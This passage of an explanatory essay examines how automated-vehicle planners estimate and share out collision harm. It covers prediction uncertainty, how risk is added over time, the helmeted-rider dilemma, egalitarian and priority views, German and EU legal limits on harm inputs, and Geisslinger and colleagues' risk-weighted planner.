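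Predictions are worst where collisions are most likely. On a separate part of the data, the miss rate was 28 per cent for road users who turned by at least 45 degrees and 12 per cent for the rest. On Waymo's benchmark for road users who interact with each other, the best model in *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) missed 38 per cent, although the two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. Predictions also get worse on unfamiliar data. When Xu and colleagues applied their model to an older dataset without retraining it, its single best guess was off by 5.1 metres after only three seconds, although velocity and heading had to be worked out from positions for every model they compared.

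A dilemma usually lasts less than six seconds. A car going at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in two seconds, and prediction errors are much smaller over two seconds than over six. But a pedestrian who has just noticed a car coming at them may freeze, jump or run, and datasets of ordinary traffic contain few such moments.

The more serious gap for the harm formula concerns the probability that the planner needs for each possible future. Xu and colleagues' model assigns a probability to each of its six predictions, but they tested only whether these probabilities rank the predictions usefully. Nobody has shown that futures assigned a 20 per cent probability happen 20 per cent of the time.

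### Why risks at successive instants don't add up

At any one instant, the collision probability is the share of possible futures in which the two outlines overlap. Calculating this for every tenth of a second and adding the results counts the same collision repeatedly.

Suppose the planner predicts 100 equally likely futures, and the car hits the pedestrian in 30 of them. The probability of a collision is then 30 per cent. A simple prediction lets the outlines of the car and the pedestrian pass through each other, so in those 30 futures they might overlap for five time steps. Adding the 30 per cent probability of overlap at each step gives 150 per cent, and steps half as long would give 300 per cent. Treating the steps as independent chances gives 83 per cent, which is a possible probability but still wrong. Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability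 For Automotive Applications*, point out that integrating the overlap probabilities over time doesn't give a probability either, because the result is in seconds.

Some engineers use the highest probability at any instant instead. That gives the right answer here, but it can be too low in other cases. If the car hits the pedestrian after one second in ten of the futures and after two seconds in ten others, the maximum is 10 per cent, but the true probability of a collision is 20 per cent.

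The way out is to count each future once, when the two first touch. If r(t) is the rate of first contacts at time t, and h(t) is the expected harm from a contact at that time, then

$$P=\int_0^T r(t)\,dt,\qquad H=\int_0^T r(t)\,h(t)\,dt$$

P is the probability of a collision within T seconds and H is the expected harm. Altendorfer and Wilkmann estimated such a probability by simulating three million paths of a vehicle that started 10 metres in front of the car. More than 60 per cent of the paths led to a collision within six seconds. A car can't run millions of simulations in a split second, so they also derived a faster formula that gives an upper bound by counting every entry into the car's outline, including repeat entries. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) approximates the share of futures that are still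 collision-free from the collision probabilities at single instants. Tolksdorf and colleagues' risk integral also covers a single instant, so a planner that uses it for a whole path must combine its values across instants in a similar way.

### Too much confidence and too little

Suppose a car will hit anyone within 1 metre of its centre line, and a pedestrian's predicted position is 2 metres from that line, with a normally distributed error. If the standard deviation is half a metre, the collision probability is about 2 per cent. With a standard deviation of 2 metres it rises to 24 per cent, but with 10 metres it falls to 8 per cent, because the pedestrian's possible positions are then spread so widely that most are outside the car's path. A designer who overstates the uncertainty as a precaution can therefore lower a path's estimated risk.

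Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, produced this effect, known as probability dilution, by simulating a small robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. When they overstated the uncertainty about the pedestrians but understated the uncertainty about the robot's own position, the robot drove slowly and reached its goal in 95 per cent of runs. When they overstated both, its average estimate of the collision risk halved, it sped up, and it reached its goal in only 67 per cent of runs.

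Overconfidence distorted the estimates more. With both uncertainties understated, the average predicted risk in the most crowded corridor was 0.09 per cent, but the robot was in contact with someone in nearly 5 per cent of time steps. The arithmetic of dilution is the same for a car as for a small robot.

In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), planners succeeded more often when the predictor's confidence estimates matched its actual errors, though their routes and travel times were somewhat longer. A lower average error didn't necessarily help, so developers who compare predictors only by average error can overlook whether those estimates are accurate.

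### The pedestrian and the oncoming car, with numbers

We can put illustrative numbers on the earlier scene with the pedestrian and the oncoming car. If the vehicle only brakes, it has a 40 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, who would then have a 10 per cent chance of serious injury. If it also steers, it misses the pedestrian but has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the oncoming car. Each car has one occupant, who has an 8 per cent chance of serious injury if the cars collide.

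$$H(\text{brake})=0.40\times 0.10=0.040$$

$$H(\text{steer})=0.10\times(0.08+0.08)=0.016$$

Braking is expected to cause 2.5 times as many serious injuries as steering. For each input, the table gives the value at which braking becomes the better choice if the other inputs stay the same.

| Input | Assumed | Braking is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| People in the oncoming car | 1 | more than 4 |
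| Chance of hitting the oncoming car | 10% | above 25% |
| Injury risk to each person in the cars | 8% | above 20% |
| Chance of hitting the pedestrian when steering | 0% | above 24% |
| Chance of hitting the pedestrian when braking | 40% | below 16% |
| Pedestrian's injury risk if hit | 10% | below 4% |
| Confidence that the object is a person | 100% | below 40% |

The last row assumes that if the object isn't a person, hitting it hurts nobody.

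Smaller errors can also combine. The cost of steering is 0.032 if there are three people in the oncoming car, and 0.024 if the chance of hitting it is 15 per cent. Neither change alone reverses the choice, but together they raise the cost to 0.048, which does.

### Does the detail matter?

Gerdes and Thornton doubted the value of highly detailed injury calculations when the vehicle isn't sure what the objects are. In this scene, much of that detail would be wasted. If the pedestrian is known to be 20 rather than assumed to be of average age, Monfort and Mueller's age effect lowers their estimated injury risk from 10 to about 5.5 per cent, which is still above 4 per cent. If the oncoming driver isn't wearing a seat belt, and this multiplies their risk by 1.8, steering has a cost of 0.022 and is still the better choice.

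Mass can matter much more. On the invented injury curve from earlier, the risk to the ego vehicle's occupant is 8 per cent when two equally heavy cars meet at a closing speed of 107 km/h. If the oncoming vehicle is instead a truck 20 times as heavy, the risk rises to about 92 per cent and the cost function gives steering a value of 0.092, more than twice the value for braking. If it is only twice as heavy, steering is still slightly better. The planner therefore needs to distinguish a truck from a car, which is usually possible from the size its sensors detect, but it doesn't need the make and model.

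This supports Gerdes and Thornton's doubts about fine detail, but the software can still calculate an expected cost when it is unsure what the object is. If it is 70 per cent sure that the object is a person, braking has an expected cost of 0.028 and the vehicle should steer. At 45 per cent, the expected cost of braking is 0.018 and the vehicle should still steer, although a planner that acted only on the most likely label would treat the object as harmless debris.

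The rules that Gerdes and Thornton prefer, which put avoiding pedestrians and cyclists ahead of avoiding vehicles, need only the object's class. But they depend on it as much as a cost function does, so someone has to decide how sure the software must be before the pedestrian rule applies. A designer might set a cautious threshold of 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected harm from braking would be only 0.004, and a car that steered anyway would do four times as much. The threshold is still attractive if nobody trusts the software's probabilities, because the rule applies whether the true figure is 30 or 60 per cent.

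More precise estimates matter only when they change which path has the lower expected harm, and choosing wrongly between nearly equal paths adds little harm. If the true totals are 0.020 and 0.019 expected serious injuries, picking the wrong path causes, on average, one extra serious injury in a thousand such scenes.

Bias in the probabilities is a stronger objection to the calculation than imprecision. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of hitting the oncoming car at 10 per cent when it is really 30. The planner calculates 0.016 for steering and steers, but the correct figure is 0.048, which is worse than braking. The calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, and seven times out of ten the cars miss each other, so steering looks like the right choice. Every vehicle with the same software would make the same mistake.

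Optimisation adds its own bias. If a planner compares 100 paths and each estimate contains some random error, the path with the lowest estimated harm will often be one whose harm the planner has underestimated. The estimates can be right on average across all paths and still be too low for the paths the vehicle takes.

Developers can look for such errors by collecting every occasion when the software gave a probability of, say, 10 per cent and counting how often the event happened. This works for positions, turns and object classes, which a fleet can check many times a day, but it works poorly for collisions because they are rare. So in an emergency the planner will have to rely on probabilities that are less well tested than those for ordinary driving.

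### Asking the other car

Vehicles could get some of the missing information by radio. The standard American safety message, designed for broadcast about ten times a second, contains a vehicle's position, speed, heading, braking and size. An oncoming car could also transmit its mass, the number of people in it and whether they are wearing seat belts. Gerdes and Thornton instead mention communication as a way to prevent one vehicle's evasive manoeuvre from making a collision unavoidable for others. Messages would also help other drivers, who have to guess what the ego vehicle will do. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) discusses how those drivers see the risk.

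In the scene above, a headcount matters only if the oncoming car holds at least five people. A message that the car has started to brake would probably be more useful, because it helps directly in estimating the chance of a collision. It also reveals much less about the people inside.

Even basic messages can compromise privacy. Anyone with receivers along a road could follow a car from home to a clinic or a place of worship. Changing the sender's identifier every few minutes makes this harder, but a rare combination of size and mass could still identify the car. If messages included the number of occupants, strangers could also learn that a driver is alone at night. Designers could reduce these risks by sending mass in broad classes and the number of occupants only when a collision is likely, though a message sent that late might not arrive in time.

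Cars may also send false passenger counts. If planners steer away from full cars, an owner has a reason to make theirs report five passengers. A digital signature proves which device sent a message, but not that the count is correct. Pedestrians may carry no transmitter, so the vehicle would still have to rely on its own sensors to find them.

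## Whose harm counts, and how it is shared

Even with perfect estimates, designers would have to choose whose harm to count, how heavily to weigh it, and whether it matters how the total is shared among people. A carmaker has a reason to favour its own customers. If it uses a written cost function, an inspector can read how much weight their harm is given. Goodall warns that a carmaker could instead hide such a preference in a neural network, software that learns its behaviour from examples, and outsiders might discover it only from years of crash statistics.

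### The passenger and everyone else

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to hit a pedestrian at 40 km/h and could swerve into a wall instead. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the pedestrian has a 33 per cent chance of a serious or worse injury. Suppose also that the car's only passenger has a 5 per cent chance of such an injury if the car hits the wall and none if it hits the pedestrian. A planner that counts both people equally chooses the wall. It would hit the pedestrian only if the designers weighted the passenger's injury at more than 6.6 times the pedestrian's. With four passengers, each facing the same risk, the wall would cause an expected 0.20 serious injuries, and any weight above 1.65 would be enough. A preference for occupants that doesn't change the planner's choice with one person in the car can therefore make it hit the pedestrian when the car is full.

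A planner that counted only harm to the car's occupants would rate hitting a pedestrian as less harmful than hitting another car, because hitting a pedestrian changes the car's velocity by about 2 km/h, while hitting another car may change it by 40 km/h.

Counting everyone equally exposes the passenger to more collisions, but often not to much injury, because the car body protects them. It sacrifices the passenger only in extreme cases, such as driving off a bridge to spare several people. The best-known surveys asked about such cases. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked Americans about a car that must kill either its passenger or pedestrians. When ten pedestrians were at stake, 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger, but average approval of the sacrifice was 23 per cent when only one was.

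Bonnefon and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to buy such cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member. In another survey, the median was 59 without government regulation requiring such sacrifices and 21 with it. The researchers feared that such regulation could delay the spread of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

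That worry depends on people buying the cars. According to *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 review by the German parliament's research service, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their systems for conditionally automated driving because of high costs and low demand, while some German manufacturers plan to launch robotaxis. Someone paying for a robotaxi ride may care less about the cost function than someone choosing a family car.

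The Moral Machine, an online game, collected 39.61 million choices between two crash outcomes from players around the world. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, see no overwhelming consensus in the results and argue that such experiments often lack realism. A forced choice also can't show why a player spared a child.

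In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to rate how relevant various considerations were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The study used both critical scenarios, where someone would probably get hurt, and ordinary ones.

| Consideration | Critical | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
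| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Everyone's claim to a full span of life | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Whether the car's action is legal | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The participants were aged 18 to 34 and recruited on a campus, so their scores are weak evidence about the wider public. Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights in a cost function may need to change with the situation, because damage to the car mattered much more in ordinary driving. But fixed weights could produce the same pattern, because when nobody is likely to get hurt, expected injury is close to zero and a scratched door makes up most of the total expected harm.

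### The rider with the helmet

Goodall's objection about the two motorcyclists looks stronger with numbers. Suppose an impact kills 40 per cent of riders without helmets. NHTSA estimates that a helmet reduces the risk of death by 37 per cent, which would bring it down to 25.2 per cent. A planner that minimises deaths would always hit the helmeted rider, even if the helmet cut the risk by only 1 per cent.

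The next table gives your risk of death if you are one of the two riders. When both riders are alike, the planner picks one at random.

| | Other rider helmeted | Other rider bare-headed |
|---|---|---|
| You wear a helmet | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| You don't | 0% | 20% |

You and the other rider are in a prisoner's dilemma. You are each safer without a helmet, whatever the other does, but if neither of you wears one, you each have a 20 per cent risk instead of the 12.6 per cent you would have if you both did.

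The long-run effect on helmet use, which a defender of the cost function might add to the sum, is practically nil for riders who calculate their own risk. If half of all riders wear helmets, wearing one raises a rider's risk in this dilemma by 8.9 percentage points on average, but lowers it by 14.8 points in any other crash of the same severity. Riding without a helmet would reduce a rider's overall risk only if such dilemmas were more common than all other crashes combined.

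But people don't always calculate. Each time the planner hits the helmeted rider instead of the bare-headed one, it saves 0.148 lives on average. A rider who stops wearing a helmet in disgust at the rule raises their own risk of death by the same 0.148 in their next crash of that severity. If there were ten such dilemmas and 80,000 other crashes a year, the benefit would disappear if ten riders in those other crashes had given up helmets because of the rule. Nobody can measure an effect that small in advance, so designers would still have to guess whether the rule would save lives overall.

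They could instead compare general rules and adopt the one with the best results when every vehicle follows it. If the planner always chose at random which rider to hit, wearing a helmet would lower your risk of death from 20 to 12.6 per cent, whatever the other rider wore. This rule would cause 0.074 additional deaths for each dilemma with one helmeted and one bare-headed rider. Always hitting the bare-headed rider would reward helmet use even more, but it would cause twice as many additional deaths, and Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, think it would look like a machine punishing people who break the law.

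The incentive to ride without a helmet is only part of the problem. Goodall objects that the planner targets people who paid for safety and spares those who didn't, which would be true even if nobody changed their habits.

### The safer car

Cars raise the same problem. Goodall points out that a planner forced to hit one of two cars will choose the one with the better safety rating if injury is likely. If only property damage is likely, it will choose the cheaper one. The owner of an expensive, well-protected car is therefore favored in a minor crash but disfavored in a serious one.

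Goodall also quotes estimates of how people's risk of death differs in the same crash. A woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old driver three times as likely as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one. A planner with good enough cameras would use all of this, so if it had to choose, it would hit a sober driver rather than a drunk one.

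This also matters in ordinary traffic, when no crash is imminent. Suppose an automated car is in the middle lane, with a truck on its left and a small car on its right. Hitting the truck would be worse, so a car that minimises expected harm keeps slightly to the right. Each shift is trivial, but over a large fleet and millions of miles, the shifts move some collisions from trucks to small cars, whose drivers never agreed to this.

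### Leaving the helmet out

Designers could withhold helmet use from the planner. If it assigns the average risk to every motorcyclist, it treats the two riders the same. This seems the best reply to the helmet case, because little is lost and the software has less to detect. But other inputs can act as proxies for helmet use.

Mass is an example. Suppose the designers withhold safety ratings, and a 1,500 kg ego vehicle must hit one of two cars at a closing speed of 100 km/h. With the invented injury curve from earlier and one person in each vehicle, the risks of serious injury are as follows:

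| The ego vehicle hits | Risk in the other car | Risk in the ego vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1,200 kg car | 9.6% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| A 2,400 kg car | 1.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With a passenger on board, the planner hits the lighter car. If the ego vehicle is an empty robotaxi, only the other car's occupant counts, so the planner hits the heavier car. It then targets the better-protected driver, as it would have done with the safety ratings. The designers can't withhold mass from the planner entirely, because it would then treat a truck like a car, and the difference between the two changed the right choice in the scene with the oncoming vehicle. They could assign one standard mass to all cars and another to all trucks. The planner would then estimate equal harm for the two cars, but its estimates would be somewhat less accurate.

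Speed raises the same problem as the helmet, but it is harder to deal with because no harm model can do without it. If one oncoming car is doing 50 km/h and another 80, hitting the slower one does less harm, so the planner hits the driver who kept to the limit rather than the one who was speeding. Any precaution that makes a person less likely to be hurt also makes the planner more likely to hit them, and designers can withhold only the precautions that matter least to the estimate.

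The risk from stand-ins also depends on the kind of harm model. In a formula such as Monfort and Mueller's, age enters only through its own term, and a designer can fix that term at the average. A neural network trained on crash outcomes could learn that people who walk slowly die more often, and so take age into account even if age is not an input. Developers can test for this by running the same simulated scene with a young pedestrian and an old one, changing gait and height to match, and checking whether the car's path changes.

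### The same total, shared differently

Suppose one path gives cyclist A a 0.04 chance of serious injury and cyclist B none, while another gives each of them a 0.02 chance. The risks add up to 0.04 on both paths, so a planner that minimises the sum ranks the paths equally. Many people would prefer the second path, for different reasons.

The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967. Expected utility theory, on which the sum is based, implies that if two outcomes are equally bad, tossing a coin between them is as bad as choosing either. Suppose the car can put the whole 0.04 on A or the whole 0.04 on B. The theory gives no reason to toss a coin, but Diamond thought there was one, because a coin gives both people a fair chance.

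One reply is that after the toss one cyclist still bears the whole risk and the other none, just as if there had been no coin. Where A and B happen to be riding is also largely luck, so chance already helps decide who is put at risk. The objection is therefore strongest when luck plays no part because every vehicle in the fleet picks the same kind of person, as with the helmeted rider.

A planner that used a coin toss to choose between the two cyclists would have to toss once and keep to the result. It chooses a new path many times a second, so if it tossed again each time, it would swerve back and forth between them. Gros and colleagues' participants were also lukewarm about lotteries, as the table above shows.

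Someone who values equality prefers 0.02 each because the gap between the two people is smaller. But someone who valued only equality would also prefer a path with risks of 0.05 and 0.05 to one with 0.05 and 0.01, although the first is worse for B and better for nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Most egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several, so the second path is still better overall. Objectors ask how the first path could be better in any respect if it helps no one.

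Parfit's alternative was to give priority to people who are worse off. On this view, cutting a risk from 0.04 to 0.03 matters more than cutting one from 0.02 to 0.01, but any cut is an improvement. Exposing two people to a risk of 0.02 each is therefore better than exposing one to 0.04 and the other to none. Raising one person's risk without lowering anyone else's is never better. This view accepts some additional harm for a better distribution, and designers have to decide how much. If they give absolute priority to the person at greatest risk, the planner will expose ten people to a risk of 0.039 to avoid exposing one person to 0.040. This makes the total expected harm nearly ten times as high, but lowers the greatest risk anyone faces by only 0.001.

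It is also unclear who is worst off. It may be the driver of an oncoming car in a single scene, but over a year it may be the pedestrian, who faces such scenes daily without a car body for protection. A planner can compare the risks of the next few seconds, but it has no data on the risks people have already borne. Priority for the worst off is therefore easier to apply to the settings of a whole fleet, where designers can look at who gets hurt over millions of miles.

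### Who created the danger

Participants in Gros and colleagues' survey rated responsibility for the danger near the middle of the scale. The researchers quote the philosopher Antti Kauppinen (2020), who holds that anyone able to do so must shift risk "from a non-liable party to a liable party". A person is liable, in his sense, if they voluntarily did something that foreseeably created the danger when they had reasonable alternatives. He argues that choosing to ride in a self-driving vehicle usually makes a person liable to some degree, so other things being equal, the vehicle should shift risk from bystanders to its users.

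A planner could apply this by discounting the harm to whoever created the danger. In the example with the pedestrian and the oncoming car, the expected harm was 0.040 serious injuries from braking and 0.016 from steering. If the pedestrian stepped out carelessly and the designers gave the pedestrian's harm half weight, the totals would be 0.020 for braking and 0.016 for steering, so the car would still steer. The car would brake if the weight were below 0.4, and it would probably hit the pedestrian, even though steering had the lower expected harm before the discount.

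But sensors detect how road users move, not why. A car drifting across the centre line looks the same whether its driver is reading a message or having a heart attack. In the Santa Monica collision, under a simple rule, the child would be responsible for crossing in the wrong place, though a child is hardly liable in Kauppinen's sense. The driver of the double-parked SUV that hid the child also contributed to the danger, but wasn't in the car's path. Kauppinen himself says that if programmers can't take into account the factors that affect liability, that is a reason not to introduce self-driving vehicles, or to restrict them.

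Liability therefore seems usable only where it depends on something the designers know beforehand. They know who is riding in the ego vehicle and who is standing on the pavement, but not why someone swerved.

### Claims, valences and profiles

Evans and colleagues propose a way to weigh people's claims without adding them up. In their ethical valence theory, every road user has a claim on the vehicle not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable society would find it to protect that person. The designers choose a moral profile, which the vehicle uses to settle conflicts between the people inside it and those outside.

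Their example ranks people by age and by whether they are on foot. Young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. They describe two profiles:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the vehicle's own passengers isn't severe.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers, as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence isn't severe.

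"Severe" means a collision beyond the speed change at which the risk of serious injury reaches about 10 per cent.

In one scenario, a vehicle must hit a young pedestrian, an oncoming car or a wall. At 27 km/h, the altruistic profile steers it into the wall and the egoistic profile steers it into the pedestrian, as their names suggest. At 54 km/h, the choices are reversed. The altruistic profile falls back on protecting the passengers because hitting the wall would put them at severe risk, while the egoistic profile spares the pedestrian, who would otherwise be at severe risk.

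The result depends heavily on the injury data. Evans and colleagues count a frontal crash as severe if the speed change exceeds 28 km/h, but in Lubbe and colleagues' German data the risk reached 10 per cent only when belted front-seat occupants hit an object at 70 km/h. With that threshold, hitting the wall at 54 km/h wouldn't count as severe, and the altruistic profile would spare the pedestrian. Evans and colleagues' harm score is also nearly the same for the pedestrian (15.7) and for the people in the car that hits the wall (15.8), although at about 50 km/h a pedestrian is several times as likely to be seriously injured.

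Because the theory doesn't add up people's claims, the planner may choose a path that injures several people of lower rank over one that injures a single person of high rank. The number of people does matter when the planner ranks groups, since a car with more high-ranking people in it gets a higher valence. The theory applies only when every available action would break a basic duty, such as not endangering anyone's life. It doesn't cover decisions such as how much room to leave a cyclist, through which planners distribute most of the risk.

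Its main advantage over a sum is that it separates two uses of the same fact. Age can affect someone's claim, because old people are injured more easily, or their valence, because society prefers to protect the young. A designer who has to enter age separately for each will notice that these are different decisions. But Evans and colleagues acknowledge that German guidelines rule out using age in the valence, and perhaps rule out all valences more specific than "pedestrian" or "cyclist".

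### The German commission

Those guidelines come from *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission that the German transport ministry (BMVI) appointed in 2016. A former constitutional judge led the commission, which included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives. Where harm is unavoidable, the guidelines require the vehicle to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission admitted that this rule can go wrong, for example if the property is a road tanker that would spill its oil, but adopted it as a workable rule with the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases.

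The commission bans any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, in unavoidable accidents. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. Yet it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", which looks like a contradiction.

The commission resolves it by looking at when someone makes the decision. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because this would treat the innocent people on board as instruments. In *Tod durch Algorithmus*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) explains that the same principle of human dignity supports an objection to algorithms that choose who dies, because permitting them could look like accepting that lives differ in worth. A programmer, however, doesn't know who the victims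 will be. The commission compares minimising injuries to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. It considers such programming justifiable if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

Read strictly, that condition excludes almost any harm-based cost function, since none lowers everyone's risk by the same amount. A weaker reading requires only that nobody's risk be higher than in today's traffic. But that could allow even hitting the helmeted rider, if the fleet crashed so rarely that helmeted riders were still safer than they are now. An intermediate reading seems best, in which no group should do worse than it would under another workable rule that treats people alike. This excludes hitting the helmeted rider, because it doubles that rider's risk compared with a random choice.

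The commission couldn't agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. It held that nobody, including a passenger, has to sacrifice their own life for others, but that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. Robinson and colleagues ask who the second rule protects, since a pedestrian on the pavement might no longer count as uninvolved once the car swerves towards them.

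### What the law allows a harm model to use

The commission's rules are recommendations, but Germany has since made some of them law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, in force since 2021, applies to driverless vehicles in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must account for their importance, ranking human life highest. If every option endangers a human life, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. The section doesn't repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims or its protection of uninvolved people.

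The European Union has a similar binding rule in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It also forbids weighting by personal characteristics when lives are at stake. The protection of people outside the vehicle must not have lower priority than that of people inside it, and the avoidance strategy should take road users' vulnerability into account. The regulation's reach is still limited because manufacturers can get EU approval for such vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500, according to *Autonomes Fahren*.

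| Input | German commission | Section 1e | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, physical condition | Banned in unavoidable accidents | No weighting between lives | No weighting between lives |
| Number of people | Perhaps, as a general rule set in advance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Property damage | Yields to injury | Ranked by importance, below life | Not mentioned |
| Type of road user | Least possible risk to vulnerable users | Not mentioned | Vulnerability counts |
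| Inside or outside the vehicle | No duty of self-sacrifice, no sacrifice of the uninvolved | Not mentioned | Those inside get no precedence |

None of the three restricts speed, mass or angle of impact, and none mentions helmets or safety ratings. A harm model that used helmets might be lawful, even if it were unfair, because a helmet isn't a feature of a person in the way age is. The EU rule clearly excludes a cost function that gives extra weight to the passenger's life.

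Robinson and colleagues report that in 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission instead recommended that automated vehicles help to even out how much harm each kind of road user suffers relative to their time on the road. A harm model could do this by giving more weight to pedestrians and cyclists. Robinson and colleagues want to limit this to normal driving, because in an unavoidable collision it would penalise people for choosing a safer way to travel. The expert group's standard for dilemmas leaves the choice of inputs largely open, because it treats a vehicle's behaviour as acceptable by default if the vehicle complied with the main ethical and legal principles throughout the events leading to the crash.

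German road traffic regulations require drivers to take special care around children and older people, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. A planner may therefore consider a person's apparent age when deciding how slowly to pass them, but not when deciding whether to hit them or someone else. A single cost function does not naturally make this distinction, because it applies the same formula whether the chance of a collision is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. The designers would have to define when harm becomes unavoidable, and have the planner replace each person's age with an average from then on.

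## Planners that compute harm to everyone, and how they performed

Researchers have built several planners that estimate harm to other people as well as to the car's occupants. The Engineer reported in 2019 that an early one, from the University of Waterloo in Canada, weighs injuries and damage in an emergency but leaves open whether the car should put its own occupants first. Khajepour said the system was designed to go into cars once carmakers and regulators had settled the ethical rules.

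Geisslinger and colleagues built rules for distributing harm into the cost function but left society to set the weights. Their planner never uses anyone's age, sex or health, so its treatment of age doesn't need to change once a collision becomes unavoidable.

### From a path to a risk for each person

The planner first generates many candidate paths from the car's current position. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely movement, with a normally distributed error around it. The planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability p of a collision at each moment along each path. This calculation accounts for errors in prediction, but not for errors in detection or in the car's own steering.

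The planner then estimates the harm H to each party on a scale from 0 to 1, using the formulas for delta-v and injury risk given earlier. One set of coefficients applies to people in vehicles and another to pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted both sets to CRSS, the American sample of police reports, and defined H as the probability of a serious or worse injury (MAIS3+). They also treated the left and right sides of a vehicle the same, so that the data wouldn't bias the planner against front-seat passengers. CRSS lacks impact speeds and medical grades, so the harm model relies on estimates of both.

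Not ranking death against lifelong injury simplifies the model but hides a large difference. On Monfort and Mueller's curves, a pedestrian hit at 60 km/h instead of 50 is about a third more likely to suffer a serious or worse injury, but nearly three times as likely to die. H would rise by about a third, while expected cost at US government prices would double.

For each person i and path u, the planner keeps only the highest risk at any moment t:

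$$R_i(u)=\max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

This avoids counting the same collision repeatedly but, as explained earlier, it can understate the risk.

### The maximum acceptable risk

The planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity and chooses only among those at the highest level available. A path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level. In one of Geisslinger and colleagues' examples, overtaking cyclists would exceed this limit, so the car stays behind them, however much time passing would save.

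The ego vehicle may face several possible collisions at once. To compare its own risk with the threshold, the planner combines them as if they were independent:

$$R_{\text{ego}}=1-\prod_k (1-R_k)$$

Three separate risks of 0.01 make about 0.03.

Below the threshold, the planner weighs risk against comfort and speed. If every path exceeds the threshold or leads to a collision, it minimises risk alone. The threshold is therefore a soft constraint. A car that accepted no risk would never move, and a strict threshold could leave a car with no permitted path.

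Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the threshold. They suggest today's human drivers as a starting point, but expect that people will accept automated vehicles only if they are much safer than that. Whoever sets the threshold also has to consider how often cars will come close to it, because limiting the risk of each path doesn't limit the total risk. If the threshold were 0.001 and a fleet overtook 1,000 cyclists at just under that risk, we would expect about one serious injury.

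### Four principles in one sum

Among valid paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost is itself a weighted sum:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_B J_B+w_E J_E+w_M J_M-w_B J_R$$

The 2022 preprint prints J_B instead of J_R at the end of this equation. That must be a misprint, because the last term would then cancel the first. The version here follows the preprint's text. For n road users, the four parts are:

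$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$$

$$J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R=\sum_i r_i R_i$$

J_B is the average risk, and J_E is the average difference in risk between two people. J_M is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and raising it to a power γ of at least 1 makes it smaller. J_R gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger. Person i's share of responsibility, r_i, ranges from 0 to just under 1.

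The planner assigns responsibility for a predicted collision on three grounds. First, it calculates the area that each road user could reach while obeying the traffic rules. If the collision lies outside that area, the road user must have broken a rule to get there. Second, drivers get a small share of responsibility for bringing a heavy vehicle into traffic. Third, a road user who had more room to avoid the collision, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash, gets a larger share.

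Because J_B is an average, adding road users to the scene can dilute the risk to one of them. Suppose overtaking a cyclist puts a risk of 0.01 on the cyclist and almost none on anyone else. J_B is about 0.005 with two road users in the scene and 0.0005 with twenty, while a plain sum would be about 0.01 in both cases. The time saved by overtaking is the same, so this term makes the planner more likely to overtake the cyclist on a busy street, even if the other people are nowhere near.

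### Where the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo criticized the planner in 2023 in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the journal that had published it. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that some of the principles had been taken out of context and that the principles may directly conflict in some scenarios.

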